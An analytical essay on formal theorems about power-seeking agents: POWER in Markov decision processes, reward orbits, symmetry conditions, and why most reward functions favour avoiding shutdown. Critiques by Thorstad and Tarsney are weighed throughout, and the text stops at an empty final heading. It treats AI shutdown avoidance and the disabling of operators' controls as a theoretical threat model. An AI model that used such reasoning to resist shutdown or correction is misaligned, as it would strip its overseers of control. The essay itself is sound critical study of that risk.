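# How the choice of environments shapes theoretical claims about power-seeking agents

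## Agents, power and ensembles of worlds

Power-seeking, in the theory of artificial agents, is behaviour that keeps or enlarges an agent's ability to bring about many kinds of outcomes. The usual examples are avoiding shutdown, gathering resources and keeping options open. In 2008 the AI researcher Steve Omohundro conjectured that advanced systems with very different aims would all have reason to behave this way, whether or not their designers had asked for it. Over the past decade a small group of researchers has tried to turn the conjecture into theorems. These concern idealised agents in idealised worlds, and they are typically about "most" agents or "most" goals. A claim about "most" needs a collection to count over and a rule for weighting its members. The rule is called a measure, and the collection together with its measure is called an ensemble.

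### Goals and situations

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the informal argument its best-known form, the instrumental convergence thesis. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental value is something it pursues because it helps achieve something else. Bostrom proposed that several instrumental values are convergent, meaning that attaining them would raise an agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. These values include self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources.

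The quoted phrase contains two ranges, one of goals and one of situations. Bostrom's own qualifications mostly concern the situations. An agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for more intelligence of its own. An agent that can't easily convert raw materials into anything useful may not find more of them worth acquiring, and a latecomer may find that its rivals have already taken everything within reach. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) states the argument with both ranges as variables: for a wide range of goals G and situations S, surviving would improve an agent's chances of achieving G in S, so agents with goal G are likely to pursue survival in S, and therefore likely to avoid shutdown in S. A result that varies G but holds S fixed supports only part of this argument.

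There is also a gap between the first step and the second. Thorstad's (2026) companion critique, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the claim that something would help with a goal from the claim that agents will pursue it. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but it does not follow that Thorstad would rob a bank, because other things matter to him too. The theorems close this gap by assuming that the agent maximises a single numerical score that includes everything it cares about.

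### States, rewards and optimal value

The standard model for this purpose is the Markov decision process (MDP), in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions and collects a reward in each state. An MDP has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a transition function T(s, a, s′) that gives the probability of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a reward function R(s) that assigns a number to each state. The transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

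In the video game Pac-Man, a state is everything on the screen at one moment, and the transition function covers the walls, the pellets and the ghosts. One could score the game in any way without changing its dynamics, the part of an MDP that determines which states each action leads to.

A policy π is a rule that picks an action in every state. To compare policies one has to weigh rewards now against rewards later, and the discount rate γ does this: it is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies each later step's reward. At γ = 0.5 a reward on the next step counts half as much as one now, and a reward on the step after that a quarter as much. The value of a policy from state s is the expected discounted total,

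V^π(s) = E[R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …], with s₀ = s,

and the optimal value V*(s) is the highest value that any policy attains from s. A reward of r on every step for ever has the value r/(1−γ), which is 2r at γ = 0.5 and 100r at γ = 0.99. When γ is near 1, then, nearly everything depends on where the agent ends up and very little on how it got there.

### POWER

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, used optimal value to define how much a state lets an agent achieve in general. They imagine that nobody knows the reward function, only a distribution from which it comes, and they average the best attainable value over that distribution. The resulting measure, which they write in capitals, is

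POWER(s, γ) = ((1−γ)/γ) · E[V*(s) − R(s)].

The expectation is over reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent collects the reward of its current state whatever it does next. The factor in front keeps POWER from growing without limit as γ approaches 1 and puts it on the same scale as the rewards. POWER is therefore roughly the reward per step that an optimal agent can expect from the next step onward.

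The simplest distribution draws each state's reward independently from one common distribution, so the rewards are independent and identically distributed (IID). Suppose the common distribution is uniform between 0 and 1, and consider an absorbing state, which the agent can never leave. Its optimal value is R(s)/(1−γ). Subtracting R(s) leaves γR(s)/(1−γ), and multiplying by the factor in front, (1−γ)/γ, gives R(s). The state's POWER is therefore the average of R(s), which is 1/2, the lowest POWER any state can have under this distribution.

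Now give the agent a choice between two self-loop states, which are states where it can choose to remain for ever. It goes to the better one and stays, so POWER is the expected maximum of two uniform draws. With n such states, the chance that all n draws fall below x is xⁿ, and the expected maximum is therefore

∫₀¹ (1 − xⁿ) dx = n/(n+1).

That gives 2/3 for two states and 3/4 for three. If the self-loop states are several steps away, the rewards along the route also count, but their weight vanishes as γ approaches 1 and POWER again tends to n/(n+1), provided the agent cannot stay anywhere else indefinitely. The gain from each extra option shrinks quickly, from 1/6 for the second to 1/132 for the eleventh.

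When γ is lower, a state's POWER depends on how far away its options are. One of Turner and colleagues' examples compares a state that immediately offers a choice of two self-loop states with a state from which the agent must pass through a corridor before choosing among three. The first has POWER 2/3 at every discount rate. The second has (1−γ)·1/2 + γ·3/4, or 1/2 + γ/4, which is larger only when γ exceeds 2/3. So the two states can rank in opposite orders of POWER for two agents in the same world if one is more patient.

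### From power to behaviour

POWER ranks states but does not by itself predict what an agent will do. To predict that, Turner and colleagues defined optimality probability, the chance that an action is optimal when the reward function is drawn at random from a given distribution. They treat it as a formal version of Bostrom's thesis: given some beliefs about what an agent is rewarded for, some actions are more likely than others to be optimal.

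*Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, Turner's plain-language companion to the paper, gives a small example. An agent can either eat candy forever or wait. After waiting, it can choose chocolate or a hug, and it keeps that choice forever. Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Waiting then yields a weighted average per step of (1−γ)·(reward of waiting) + γ·(the larger of the chocolate and hug rewards), which has mean (1−γ)/2 + 2γ/3 = 1/2 + γ/6. Because candy's reward is uniform, the chance that it falls below any number between 0 and 1 equals that number, so waiting is optimal with probability 1/2 + γ/6. An agent that cares only about the next step is as likely to eat the candy as to wait. As γ approaches 1, the probability that waiting is optimal rises to 2/3, because two of the three final states can be reached only by waiting.

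In this example, the action that more agents take also leads to more POWER for patient agents. This is not always the case, because POWER averages the size of the best payoff, while optimality probability measures only how often an action is optimal. Turner and colleagues used a reward distribution in which high rewards are common and low ones rare, with a mean of 2/3 and a median of about 0.71. A single draw from it exceeds the average of two other draws about 53% of the time, although both have the same mean. Suppose one action leads to a single absorbing state, and another leads through several states whose rewards are averaged together, with some small choice on the way. The second action can have more POWER and still be suboptimal under most reward draws. Turner and colleagues used this principle to prove that seeking more POWER is not always more likely to be optimal, and then looked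 for conditions under which it is.

### Shutdown on a grid

The December 2020 version of their paper applies optimality probability to shutdown in a small grid from the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. The grid has eleven states, one of which represents shutdown, and the agent can remain in any of them.

As γ approaches 1, the rewards the agent collects on the way stop mattering. Cycling among several states does not help, since the average reward around a cycle cannot exceed the reward of its best state. An optimal agent therefore goes to the state with the highest reward and stays there. Under IID rewards from any continuous distribution, each of the eleven states is equally likely to be that state, so the agent chooses shutdown in 1/11 of the draws and avoids it in the other 10/11.

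The number comes entirely from symmetry and counting. It does not require a uniform distribution or an agent that dislikes being shut down. Turner and colleagues add that policies which prevent shutdown are optimal for 10/11 of the draws, however complex those policies are. The share rises with the number of self-loop states, and with a hundred, one of them shutdown, it would be 99/100. A sceptic can always write down a reward function that makes shutdown the best outcome, but according to the companion essay, such functions are rare in this ensemble.

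### Three choices behind "most agents seek power"

The main result of the conference version of *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) is that in environments with certain symmetries "most reward functions make it optimal to seek power". Shortening this to "most agents seek power" leaves out three choices: which rewards to count over, which dynamics to consider, and how to divide the world into states. The grid makes it possible to change them one at a time.

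**The ensemble of rewards.** The figure of 10/11 depends on IID draws, which treat every state alike. The share falls if shutdown is more likely than the other states to have the highest reward, and one can construct a distribution that favours any chosen action. The choice can matter even among IID distributions. Turner and colleagues proved that the transition graph alone does not always determine which action is more likely to be optimal. In one of their small environments, two actions tie under uniform rewards, but under the skewed distribution described above, one of them is optimal with probability (10 + 3γ − 3γ²)/20, about 54% at γ = 0.5. The 2021 version drops the IID assumption and instead counts over the ways of swapping rewards between states.

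Some of this treatment follows from the wish to assume nothing about the agent's goals. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) spells out what "randomly generated" goals should then mean. The distribution should be as likely to produce any assignment of utilities to outcomes as any reshuffling of those utilities, rule out no region of possible assignments, and give probability zero to agents that value all outcomes equally, since those effectively have no goals. This seems to me the right way to describe ignorance about goals, which is different from describing a process that produces them.

 

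Tarsney's three conditions describe an observer who knows nothing about an agent's goals, not how any agent comes to have its goals. Thorstad illustrates this with someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives another possible set of values, but it does not follow that the person could easily have had those values. Turner conceded in the companion essay that realistic tasks do not have IID rewards, and in May 2023 added a note calling the essay correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment", because it misrepresents what reward functions do in training.

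One response is to do without a distribution over goals. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, calls such a distribution "the known weak point of the power-seeking theorems" and ranks one state at least as high as another only when its optimal value is at least as high under every utility function. This rule leaves some pairs of states unranked, and POWER is one of several ways to rank them. On the grid, the rule does not rank shutdown against any other square, because a reward function that gives reward only for being shut down favors the shutdown state, while one that gives reward only for standing on the other square favors that square. Deriving the 10/11 figure therefore requires weighting the reward functions again.

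**The ensemble of dynamics.** The grid is a single world, so 10/11 is a share of goals, not of environments. The 2021 theorems cover many more worlds, namely all those that meet a symmetry condition (roughly, the options after one action must include a relabelled copy of the options after another). Turner and colleagues point out that many environments with shutdown have such symmetries. But the theorems show only that the condition is sufficient, not what proportion of environments meet it.

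Dynamics that create no tendency toward power-seeking are easy to find. If the world is a tree in which every state branches into the same number of new states, down to the same depth, then IID rewards favour no action over any other, because the branches from each state are identical up to relabelling. In the companion essay's example, someone who must reach a random point on Earth will usually do well to drive to the airport first, but not if they own a private jet that can take off from anywhere. The goals are the same with or without the jet, and only the available moves differ. Claiming that most environments reward power-seeking would require a measure over dynamics as well as over goals, such as a distribution over random transition graphs.

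Even for a fixed world, the modeller must choose what counts as one state, and this choice affects the probability that shutdown contains the best state. The grid has a single shutdown state and ten others. Suppose the model instead had m shutdown states, each a self-loop with its own independent reward, and the other ten states were unchanged. Shutdown would then contain the best state with probability m/(m+10), which is 1/11 when m = 1, 1/2 when m = 10, and 9/10 when m = 90.

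Thorstad builds an objection on this by replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of connected states that the agent can never leave, in which it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour entering it. A defender of the theorems can accept this, but then designers have an easy way to make agents harmless. Or the defender can reply that a sophisticated agent would see that the states in Dreamland are much alike and value them similarly, which seems the more natural answer. But if near-identical states should not each get an independent reward, then counting states was never a safe guide to what the agent would do. The count behind 10/11 would then need a separate argument that the ten other squares differ from one another in ways that matter to the agent's goals, while the ways of being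 shut down do not. Such an argument may well exist, since a working agent can do many different things and a switched-off one cannot. It would have to rest on facts about the agent and its world, because the list of states is an assumption of the theorem.

A tendency found under one set of these choices may not hold in the environments that agents will actually face. Going from "10/11 of the draws" to "expect this agent to avoid shutdown" is a typicality argument, of a kind that physicists also use and dispute. If the tendency holds under every reasonable change of rewards, dynamics and description, the argument can succeed because the choice of ensemble hardly matters. If it holds only in some ensembles, someone has to show that real agents and their environments resemble those ensembles more than the others.

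## Permuted rewards in a fixed environment

Turner and colleagues kept the IID assumption in the December 2020 version of their paper because they could prove little of interest without it. Even with the assumption, they could not always determine from the transition graph alone which of two actions was more likely to be optimal.

Suppose one action leads to a self-loop state with reward X. Another leads to a corridor state with reward X₁ and then to an absorbing state with reward X₂, for a weighted average per step of Y = (1−γ)X₁ + γX₂. If rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, the chance that X falls below Y equals the mean of Y, which is 1/2, so the two actions are equally likely to be optimal. Now let the chance that a reward falls below x be F(x) = x², the skewed distribution in which high rewards are common. The chance that X falls below Y becomes the mean of Y², which is 1/2 − γ(1−γ)/9,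 so the corridor is less likely to be optimal than the self-loop at every discount rate strictly between 0 and 1. This happens because averaging two rewards tends to give a value closer to the mean, which is below the median in this distribution.

The environment in Turner and colleagues' proof behaves similarly. The effect is also small there and vanishes as γ approaches 0 or 1, but because of it, a general theorem about IID rewards has to leave some comparisons open.

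The 2021 conference version instead starts from an arbitrary reward function and counts over the ways to permute its rewards, keeping the environment fixed.

### Orbits, options and copies

The orbit of a reward function contains every reward function that can be made by rearranging its rewards among the states. In an environment with k states, the orbit has k! members if all the rewards differ and fewer if some repeat. For example, a function that rewards one state out of eleven and gives nothing elsewhere has an orbit of eleven. Every reward function belongs to exactly one orbit, so a claim that holds within each orbit holds for any starting list of rewards.

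The theorem also needs a precise notion of an option. From a given starting state, each policy produces a list of discounted visits, with one entry per state. If the agent starts in s₁, moves to s₂ and stays there, the entries for s₁, s₂ and an unvisited s₃ are

(1, γ/(1−γ), 0).

The policy's value is the sum of these entries, each multiplied by its state's reward. Two policies with the same list have the same value under every reward function, so Turner and colleagues treat the lists as the agent's options.

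The copy condition holds between two actions, a and a′, if some swap of states turns every option after a′ into an option after a. The swap must exchange states in pairs and leave the rest unchanged. Thorstad explains the condition with an environment from the conference paper, in which an agent can enter a room on the left or a room on the right and cannot come back out. Each room has an entrance and two further states, and the agent can move back and forth between those two. In the right room it can also remain in either of them, while in the left room it can remain in only one. Swapping each state on the left with its counterpart on the right turns every route through the left room into a route through the right room. The reverse fails because the right room has one more state in which the agent can remain.

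The states that a and a′ lead to must also be reachable only by taking one of those two actions. Otherwise the swap could change the value of a third action.

The conclusion is an inequality between two counts. For every reward function R,

(number of functions in R's orbit that favour a over a′) ≥ (number that favour a′ over a).

Here a function favours a over a′ if a is optimal under it and a′ is not. Functions that make both actions optimal, or neither, are not counted. Turner and colleagues use "most" reward functions to mean that the inequality holds for every R, and they prove that it does at every discount rate if the environment meets the two conditions. They also prove a similar result for POWER. If the options from one state include a copy of the options from another, then at least as many arrangements give the first state more POWER than the second as give it less.

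### Why a swap is enough

Suppose a′ is optimal under a reward function R and a is not. Then the best option after a′ has a value v that no option after a reaches. Applying the swap to R exchanges the rewards of the paired states. The copy of that best option lies after a and has value v under the new rewards. Each option after a′ is now worth what its copy was worth under R, which was less than v because all the copies lie after a. So a now beats a′. The other actions keep their old values, none of which exceeded v, so a is optimal.

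Swapping the rewards twice restores the original ones, so the swap never turns two different reward functions into the same one. Each member of the orbit that favours a′ therefore has its own partner that favours a, so at least as many members favour a as favour a′. If a also offers useful options beyond the copy, as the right-hand room does, some orbits contain members favouring a that have no partner, and in those orbits more members favour a than a′.

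The argument never uses the shape of a distribution. The skewed distribution caused trouble because one path kept the agent in a single state while the other split its time between two. No swap of states can turn one such path into the other, so the copy condition fails and the theorem does not apply. Turner and colleagues thus made their result general over rewards by restricting the environments, and randomly generated environments will seldom have the required symmetry.

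Suppose a distribution gives every member of an orbit the same probability. Tarsney calls such distributions symmetric. The inequality between counts is then an inequality between probabilities within each orbit, and summing over orbits makes a at least as likely as a′ to be optimal. IID distributions are symmetric, but so are others, such as one that picks a single state at random to reward and gives nothing elsewhere. Its rewards are not independent, because a reward in one state rules out a reward in any other.

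### An orbit worked by hand

In one example, a very patient agent must end up in one of three self-loop states: shutdown, A or B. It can reach A and B only by staying switched on. The three states' rewards are 3, 1 and 0, in some order.

| Reward of shutdown | Reward of A | Reward of B | Where the agent ends up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0 | Shutdown |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | Shutdown |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | A |
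| 0 | 3 | 1 | A |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | B |
| 0 | 1 | 3 | B |

Four of the six arrangements avoid shutdown. Swapping the rewards of shutdown and A turns the two rows that favour shutdown into the two that favour A. This swap is enough to prove the "most" inequality, but it shows only that avoidance is at least as common as shutdown. Swapping the rewards of shutdown and B instead gives the last two rows, so the two swaps together show that avoidance is twice as common as shutdown.

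Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, list an orbit of the same kind for Pac-Man, who can die at once to a ghost or survive to reach a cherry or an apple, with utilities of 10, 5 and 0. They then prove a general result. If n swaps each turn every orbit member favouring shutdown into one favouring survival, and no two swaps ever produce the same reward function, then the members favouring survival outnumber those favouring shutdown by at least n to 1. The second condition prevents double counting. The table meets it because A has the highest reward after one swap and B has it after the other.

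This settled whether an environment with a million suitable swaps creates a stronger tendency than an environment with one, which the conference paper had left open. It also shows that the figure of 10/11 for the eleven-state grid holds without IID rewards, provided the eleven rewards all differ. The orbit then has 11! = 39,916,800 members, and shutdown has the highest reward in 10! = 3,628,800 of them. The share avoiding shutdown is therefore 10/11 in every such orbit, not just on average over random draws. If two states share the highest reward, there are 55 ways to place the pair, and shutdown is tied for best in 10 of them but never the sole best.

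The number n measures how large one set of options is relative to another, so doubling both leaves it unchanged. If there are two ways of being shut down and 51 other final states, the larger set contains 25 separate copies of the smaller one, and the theorem guarantees a share of 25/26, or 96.15%. Counting the states directly gives 51/53, or 96.23%. The theorem also covers decision procedures that do not maximise anything, as long as changing their inputs can redirect them from one set of outcomes to the other.

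### Where patient agents end up

At ordinary discount rates, the copy condition places strict requirements on when rewards arrive. In the earlier example of taking candy or waiting for chocolate or a hug, suppose candy has reward 3, chocolate has reward 2, and the hug and the waiting step have reward 0. The agent takes the candy. Now swap the rewards of candy and chocolate. At γ = 0.5, candy is worth 2 per step and waiting for chocolate is worth 0.5·0 + 0.5·3 = 1.5, so the agent still takes the candy despite the swap. With γ near 1, waiting for chocolate is worth almost 3, so the swap makes the agent wait.

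Turner and colleagues therefore proved a separate theorem, numbered 6.13 in the conference version, for agents that maximise their average reward per step over an unlimited future. It replaces the list of discounted visits with the long-run share of time the agent spends in each state. An agent that stays in a self-loop state spends all its time there, and an agent that alternates between two states spends half its time in each. Let D and D′ be two sets of such long-run patterns, both available from the starting state. Suppose D contains a relabelled copy of D′, and the states that occur in D or D′ do not occur in any other pattern that could be uniquely best. Then, in every orbit, at least as many members lead the agent into D as into D′. The route to the final pattern no longer matters, so the theorem applies to more environments.

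Its corollary, 6.14, concerns shutdown. For any self-loop state, if the agent can also reach another self-loop state, then under most reward functions, in the sense defined above, an agent maximising average reward ends up somewhere other than the first. With only two self-loop states, equally many reward functions can favour each, but a third creates a strict majority for ending up elsewhere. Turner and colleagues stress that the corollary concerns where agents end up and not how they get there. A robot that could idle in the middle of a room may still pass through it, and the corollary implies only that the robot tends not to stay there for good. Shutdown differs because an agent that enters it stays there, so an agent that tends not to end up in shutdown must tend not to enter it. In Pac-Man, where death leads to an absorbing game-over screen, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid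 dying immediately and to reach some later ending instead.

The corollary relies on no property of shutdown except that it is absorbing. It applies equally to every other self-loop state, including one in which the agent controls everything, so most reward functions do not send the agent there either. They tend to lead the agent away from any single final state and towards whichever group of final states is larger. Thorstad's Dreamland example enlarges the shutdown region and can therefore reverse the tendency to avoid shutdown.

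The 2020 version also shows that, in the limit where γ approaches 1, staying put is always among the actions that seek the most POWER, if the agent is able to stay put. Anything the agent could reach after moving now, it can also reach by moving later, and in the limit the delay makes no difference. "Seeking power" here therefore means avoiding a loss of POWER, because the agent cannot expect any action to raise it. This fits shutdown avoidance well but fits gathering resources less well, unless the modeller measures POWER at a lower γ. Turner and colleagues only conjectured that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of other agents, and Thorstad objects that they gave little argument for it.

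### What the inequalities leave open

According to a footnote in the conference paper, the inequalities hold for pairs of actions, not jointly. Suppose an agent can choose from five self-loop states, two reached by the action "right" and one by each of three other actions. Five different rewards can be arranged over these states in 120 ways. The best state is reached by "right" in 48 arrangements and by each of the other actions in 24. "Right" is therefore optimal twice as often as any other single action, but some other action is optimal in 72 of the 120 arrangements. The 2020 version includes an example with the same proportion, in which the action most likely to be optimal has a probability of only 2/5. To conclude that a majority of reward functions favour avoiding shutdown, one has to compare shutdown with all the alternatives together, as the hand-worked orbit does.

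An action can also lead to a state with higher POWER yet be less likely to be optimal, if it reaches many of its options by a detour. In an example from Turner and colleagues, the agent first moves to either B or C. From B it can stay forever or go on to C, and C leads to two absorbing states, D and E. An agent in B can thus end up in B, D or E, and an agent in C only in D or E. Under uniform IID rewards and with γ near 1, B has POWER 3/4 and C has POWER 2/3, but moving to B is optimal with probability only 1/3, and moving to C with probability 2/3.

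The reason is that stopping in B on the way to C never helps. Spending k steps in B and then moving on is worth

(1−γᵏ)·(value of staying in B for ever) + γᵏ·(value of going straight to C).

This is a weighted average of the two simpler plans, so at least one of them is as good or better. The agent goes to B only if B has the highest reward of the three final states. B's extra POWER comes from counting D and E among its options, although an agent with the highest reward at either would have gone straight to C. This doesn't affect the long-run theorem, which isn't about the agent's first move. But we can infer that agents will tend to go to a state because it has more POWER only if the graph has no such detours.

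Another difficulty is that POWER counts an option in full however hard it is to find. One possible policy is to buy the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that the buyer has the power to win. Turner and colleagues give the example of an agent that has 10 to the power of 10¹⁰ actions and a choice between two rooms. In the left room, half of the actions lead to one final state and half to another. The right room has three final states, but two of them can each be reached by only one particular action. For an optimal agent with γ near 1 and uniform IID rewards, POWER is 3/4 in the right room and 2/3 in the left. An agent that learned by trial and error would almost certainly find only one of the final states on the right, so its effective POWER would be 1/2 there and 2/3 on the left. Turner and colleagues define a variant of POWER for such agents that counts only the policies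 an agent knows how to produce, but the orbit theorems in the conference paper assume optimal policies.

The orbits cover a limited range of goals. Each reward belongs to a state, and the agent maximises a discounted sum or long-run average of rewards. No orbit includes the goal of finishing one task before starting another unless the states record what has already happened. Tarsney regards this restriction as one of two main limits of the earlier theorems, along with their assumptions about the situations an agent faces, so he works with arbitrary utilities over final outcomes instead.

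### Giving every arrangement the same weight

Another footnote in the conference paper defines "most" using the counting measure, which gives each member of an orbit equal weight. This is the obvious choice for a finite set, but the environment does not determine it, and a different weighting can reverse the conclusion.

Suppose a designer wants the three-state agent to prefer shutdown and, with probability 0.9, gives shutdown a reward of 3 and the other two states 1 and 0, in that order. The other five arrangements result from errors and have probability 0.02 each. Shutdown is then optimal with probability 0.92, even though avoiding it is optimal under four of the six arrangements.

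Turner and colleagues state their theorems for probability distributions over reward functions as well as for single functions, but the distributional version covers such a case only as a claim about a family of rearranged distributions. The designer's distribution has six rearranged versions, each with the probability of 0.9 on a different row of the table, and in four of them avoiding shutdown is the more probable outcome. The theorem is correct about this family, but it gives no reason to think that the designer's own distribution is one of the four.

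Suppose the arrangements that avoid shutdown outnumber the others by n to 1, and an average arrangement favouring shutdown is L times as probable as an average arrangement avoiding it. The odds that the agent avoids shutdown are then n to L. In the designer's case, n is 2 and L is 0.46/0.02 = 23, so the odds are 2 to 23 and the probability is 0.08. The theorem supplies n, which the environment determines. It does not supply L, because L depends on how the agent came to have its goals, and the model does not include that process.

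Thorstad's objection, which he calls the motivational inertness of involution, is in effect about L. An involution is a swap of the kind used in the proof. He imagines an agent in the two-room environment who values shutdown at 3 and the seven other states at 0, 0, 2, 2, 0, 1 and 1. These values have 1,680 distinct arrangements, and only 210 of them leave the 3 on shutdown. But the agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them. The count could matter only as evidence about what agents built or trained a little differently would have valued. Thorstad argues that it provides such evidence only if the rearranged values could easily have come about.

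Thorstad doubts that they could, and he extends his example of the old lady crossing the street to show why adding options does not help. Suppose he values helping, robbing, blackmailing and murdering her at 1, −100, −150 and −500. Of the 24 arrangements of these numbers, 18 give a crime the highest value. Each new crime would raise that share, but not the chance that he has become a criminal. In terms of the odds above, a longer list of crimes increases n, but it also increases L, because each perverse arrangement becomes less likely. So for Thorstad, a large n is no evidence unless someone shows that L does not keep pace.

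This criticism is correct about what the theorem can establish alone, and Turner and colleagues concede part of it in the conference paper. They write that, without prior information, one should expect an arbitrary reward function to incentivise power-seeking under their conditions. They add that such information exists, since designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They still worry that designers may find it hard to pick out the members of an orbit that do not reward harmful power-seeking. That worry may be justified, but it is about how designers specify rewards in practice, and the orbit theorem does not support it.

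Thorstad's analogy has its own weakness, however. A decent upbringing makes people more likely to help than to rob because the two differ morally, but being shut down and staying on need not differ in this way. In the 2020 version, Turner and colleagues mention rewards for cleaning a room, making coffee or creating a vaccine for a deadly virus, and point out that a deactivated agent can earn none of them. People build agents to do such things, so designers' good intentions can make arrangements that favour shutdown less probable than the count implies. L would then be below 1, and the tendency would be stronger than n to 1. Thorstad reaches the opposite conclusion by assuming that the alternatives to shutdown involve grievous harm to humanity, which a competent moral learner would reject.

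Much of the disagreement therefore depends on what the other final states are. The designer wants A to beat shutdown if A is a finished pot of coffee, but wants shutdown to beat A if A is a world in which the agent has disabled its operators' controls. The theorem applies equally to both cases because it describes final states only by their position in the graph. In practice the two cases can be hard to separate, since an agent that values the coffee highly enough may also have a reason to interfere with the controls.

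Some members of an orbit represent mistakes a designer could make. If the intended rewards are 3 for shutdown, 2.9 for A and 0 for B, a slight error is enough to make A the best state. The agent then avoids shutdown, but it loses only 0.1 per step by the intended rewards. Turner and colleagues cite a general bound on such losses. If a mistaken reward function is within ε of the intended one in every state, the agent loses at most 2ε/(1−γ) in total, or 2ε per step. Exchanging the 3 and the 0 is a far larger error, but the count gives it the same weight as the slight one.

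Designers may also be unable to write down every arrangement. A programmer who rewards Pac-Man for eating pellets attaches points to a feature that many screens share. Most rearrangements would scatter those points over unrelated screens, following no rule that anyone would think of using. Turner and Tadepalli allow for this by counting only the part of an orbit that lies within a specified set of permitted inputs, and by requiring their swaps to stay inside that set. This requirement is needed because, if the only permitted rows in the hand-worked table were the two that favour shutdown and one that favours A, shutdown would win two to one. Someone who applies the n/(n+1) result to a real system must therefore show that the reward functions people would write for it include enough of the rearranged ones.

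## Randomly generated transition graphs

One could test how common the copy condition is by generating environments at random. In the June 2021 version of their paper, Turner and colleagues wrote that randomly generated MDPs are unlikely to satisfy their sufficient conditions, whereas the long-run theorem, 6.13, applies to many of the structured environments that researchers use. They attribute this to the repeated structure in those environments. For example, if a robot can move around three similar rooms, its position consists of a room number and a place within the room, and its long-run patterns fall into three sets that differ only in the room number.

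### Exact copies in a Garnet

Reinforcement learning researchers often test algorithms on random MDPs. One common generator, Garnet, takes the number of states, the number of actions, and the branching factor, which is the number of different states each action can lead to. *Is the Bellman residual a bad proxy?* (Geist, Piot and Pietquin, 2016) uses 100 Garnets with 30 states, 4 actions and a branching factor of 2 to compare two ways of training a policy. For each of the 120 state-action pairs, the generator picks two different next states at random. It then cuts the interval from 0 to 1 at a random point and uses the lengths of the two pieces as the probabilities of those states. 10% of the states carry a reward, drawn uniformly between 1 and 2.

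Geist and colleagues describe Garnets as abstract but "representative of the problems that might be encountered in practice". That may be enough for comparing two training methods. For power-seeking, the most important property of an environment is whether the agent can do something it can't undo, and Garnet has no setting that controls this.

The copy condition fails in a Garnet because the transition probabilities are random. Suppose action a′ leads to one state with probability 0.31 and to another with probability 0.69. Relabelling the states does not change these numbers, so a copy of an option that starts with a′ must start with an action that has the same two probabilities. The probabilities of any other action a are drawn independently from a continuous range, so they match exactly with probability zero. With 30 states and six pairs of actions in each, there are 180 pairs to compare,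 and the probability that any of them match is still zero.

Exact matches also have probability zero under the long-run theorem, because the long-run shares of time it compares change whenever one of the probabilities along the way changes. The corollary about shutdown needs at least two self-loop states, but a Garnet with a branching factor of 2 has none, since every action can lead to either of two different states.

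Making the moves deterministic removes the random probabilities but does not restore the copies. Most states of a large random graph can reach most others, as shown below, so copying one action's options would require relabeling nearly the whole graph. In 1963, Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi proved that almost all large graphs have no symmetry. The simplest symmetry is a swap of two nodes. In a graph of 30 nodes where each pair is linked with probability 1/2, a swap leaves the graph unchanged only if the two nodes have the same links to each of the other 28, which has probability 1/2²⁸. The chance that this holds for any of the 435 pairs is less than two in a million. Things that people build are often more symmetric because they repeat parts. For example, two dead-end corridors of the same length off the same room can be swapped without changing the floor plan.

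Agents in random environments may still tend to seek power. Even without exact copies, an environment could favour staying switched on by a wide margin, depending on which states the agent can reach from each state.

### When nothing can be lost

Let g(s) be the highest long-run average reward that any policy attains from state s. If the agent can get from s to s′, it can go there first and then follow the best policy from s′. The trip takes a finite time on average, so low rewards along the way don't affect the average over an unlimited future, and g(s) is at least g(s′). If the agent can also get back, g(s′) is at least g(s), so the two are equal. In a communicating environment, g is therefore equal for every pair of states. This is true even when moves are random, because each attempt to reach s′ has some chance of success and an agent that misses can try again from wherever it lands.

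As γ approaches 1, POWER becomes the average of g over reward functions:

POWER(s, 1) = E[g(s)].

For each reward function, g is the same in every state, so POWER is also the same in every state. This argument doesn't depend on any symmetry in the dynamics, and it holds for any bounded distribution of rewards. So in a communicating environment, a very patient agent has no reason to prefer one state over another for its POWER. The agent still pursues its goals, but it has no reason to protect its options because it cannot lose any.

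At lower discount rates, POWER can vary between states, but not by much between neighbouring ones. Turner and colleagues proved that if two states can reach each other in one step with certainty, and rewards lie between b and c, their POWER differs by at most (c−b)(1−γ). For rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, that is 0.01. The same reasoning gives a bound of (c−b)(1−γᵈ) for states d steps apart. An agent with four actions has about a million (4¹⁰) possible ten-step routes, so a typical trip in a random graph with a million states takes ten steps or a little more. For ten steps, the bound is about 0.10 at γ = 0.99 and 0.01 at γ = 0.999. An agent in a much larger world therefore needs to be only slightly more patient for the differences to become negligible.

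Adding a single state to a symmetric environment can create large differences in POWER. Suppose there are 99 self-loop states with deterministic moves between any two of them, and rewards are IID and uniform between 0 and 1. For a patient agent, each state has POWER 99/100 by the n/(n+1) formula. The environment is fully symmetric, so no action leads to more POWER than any other. If we add an absorbing shutdown state that the agent can enter from anywhere, shutdown has POWER 1/2. The other states have 100/101, slightly more than before, because shutdown is one more place to end up. The agent therefore loses almost half its POWER if it enters shutdown.

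### How often a random graph has a point of no return

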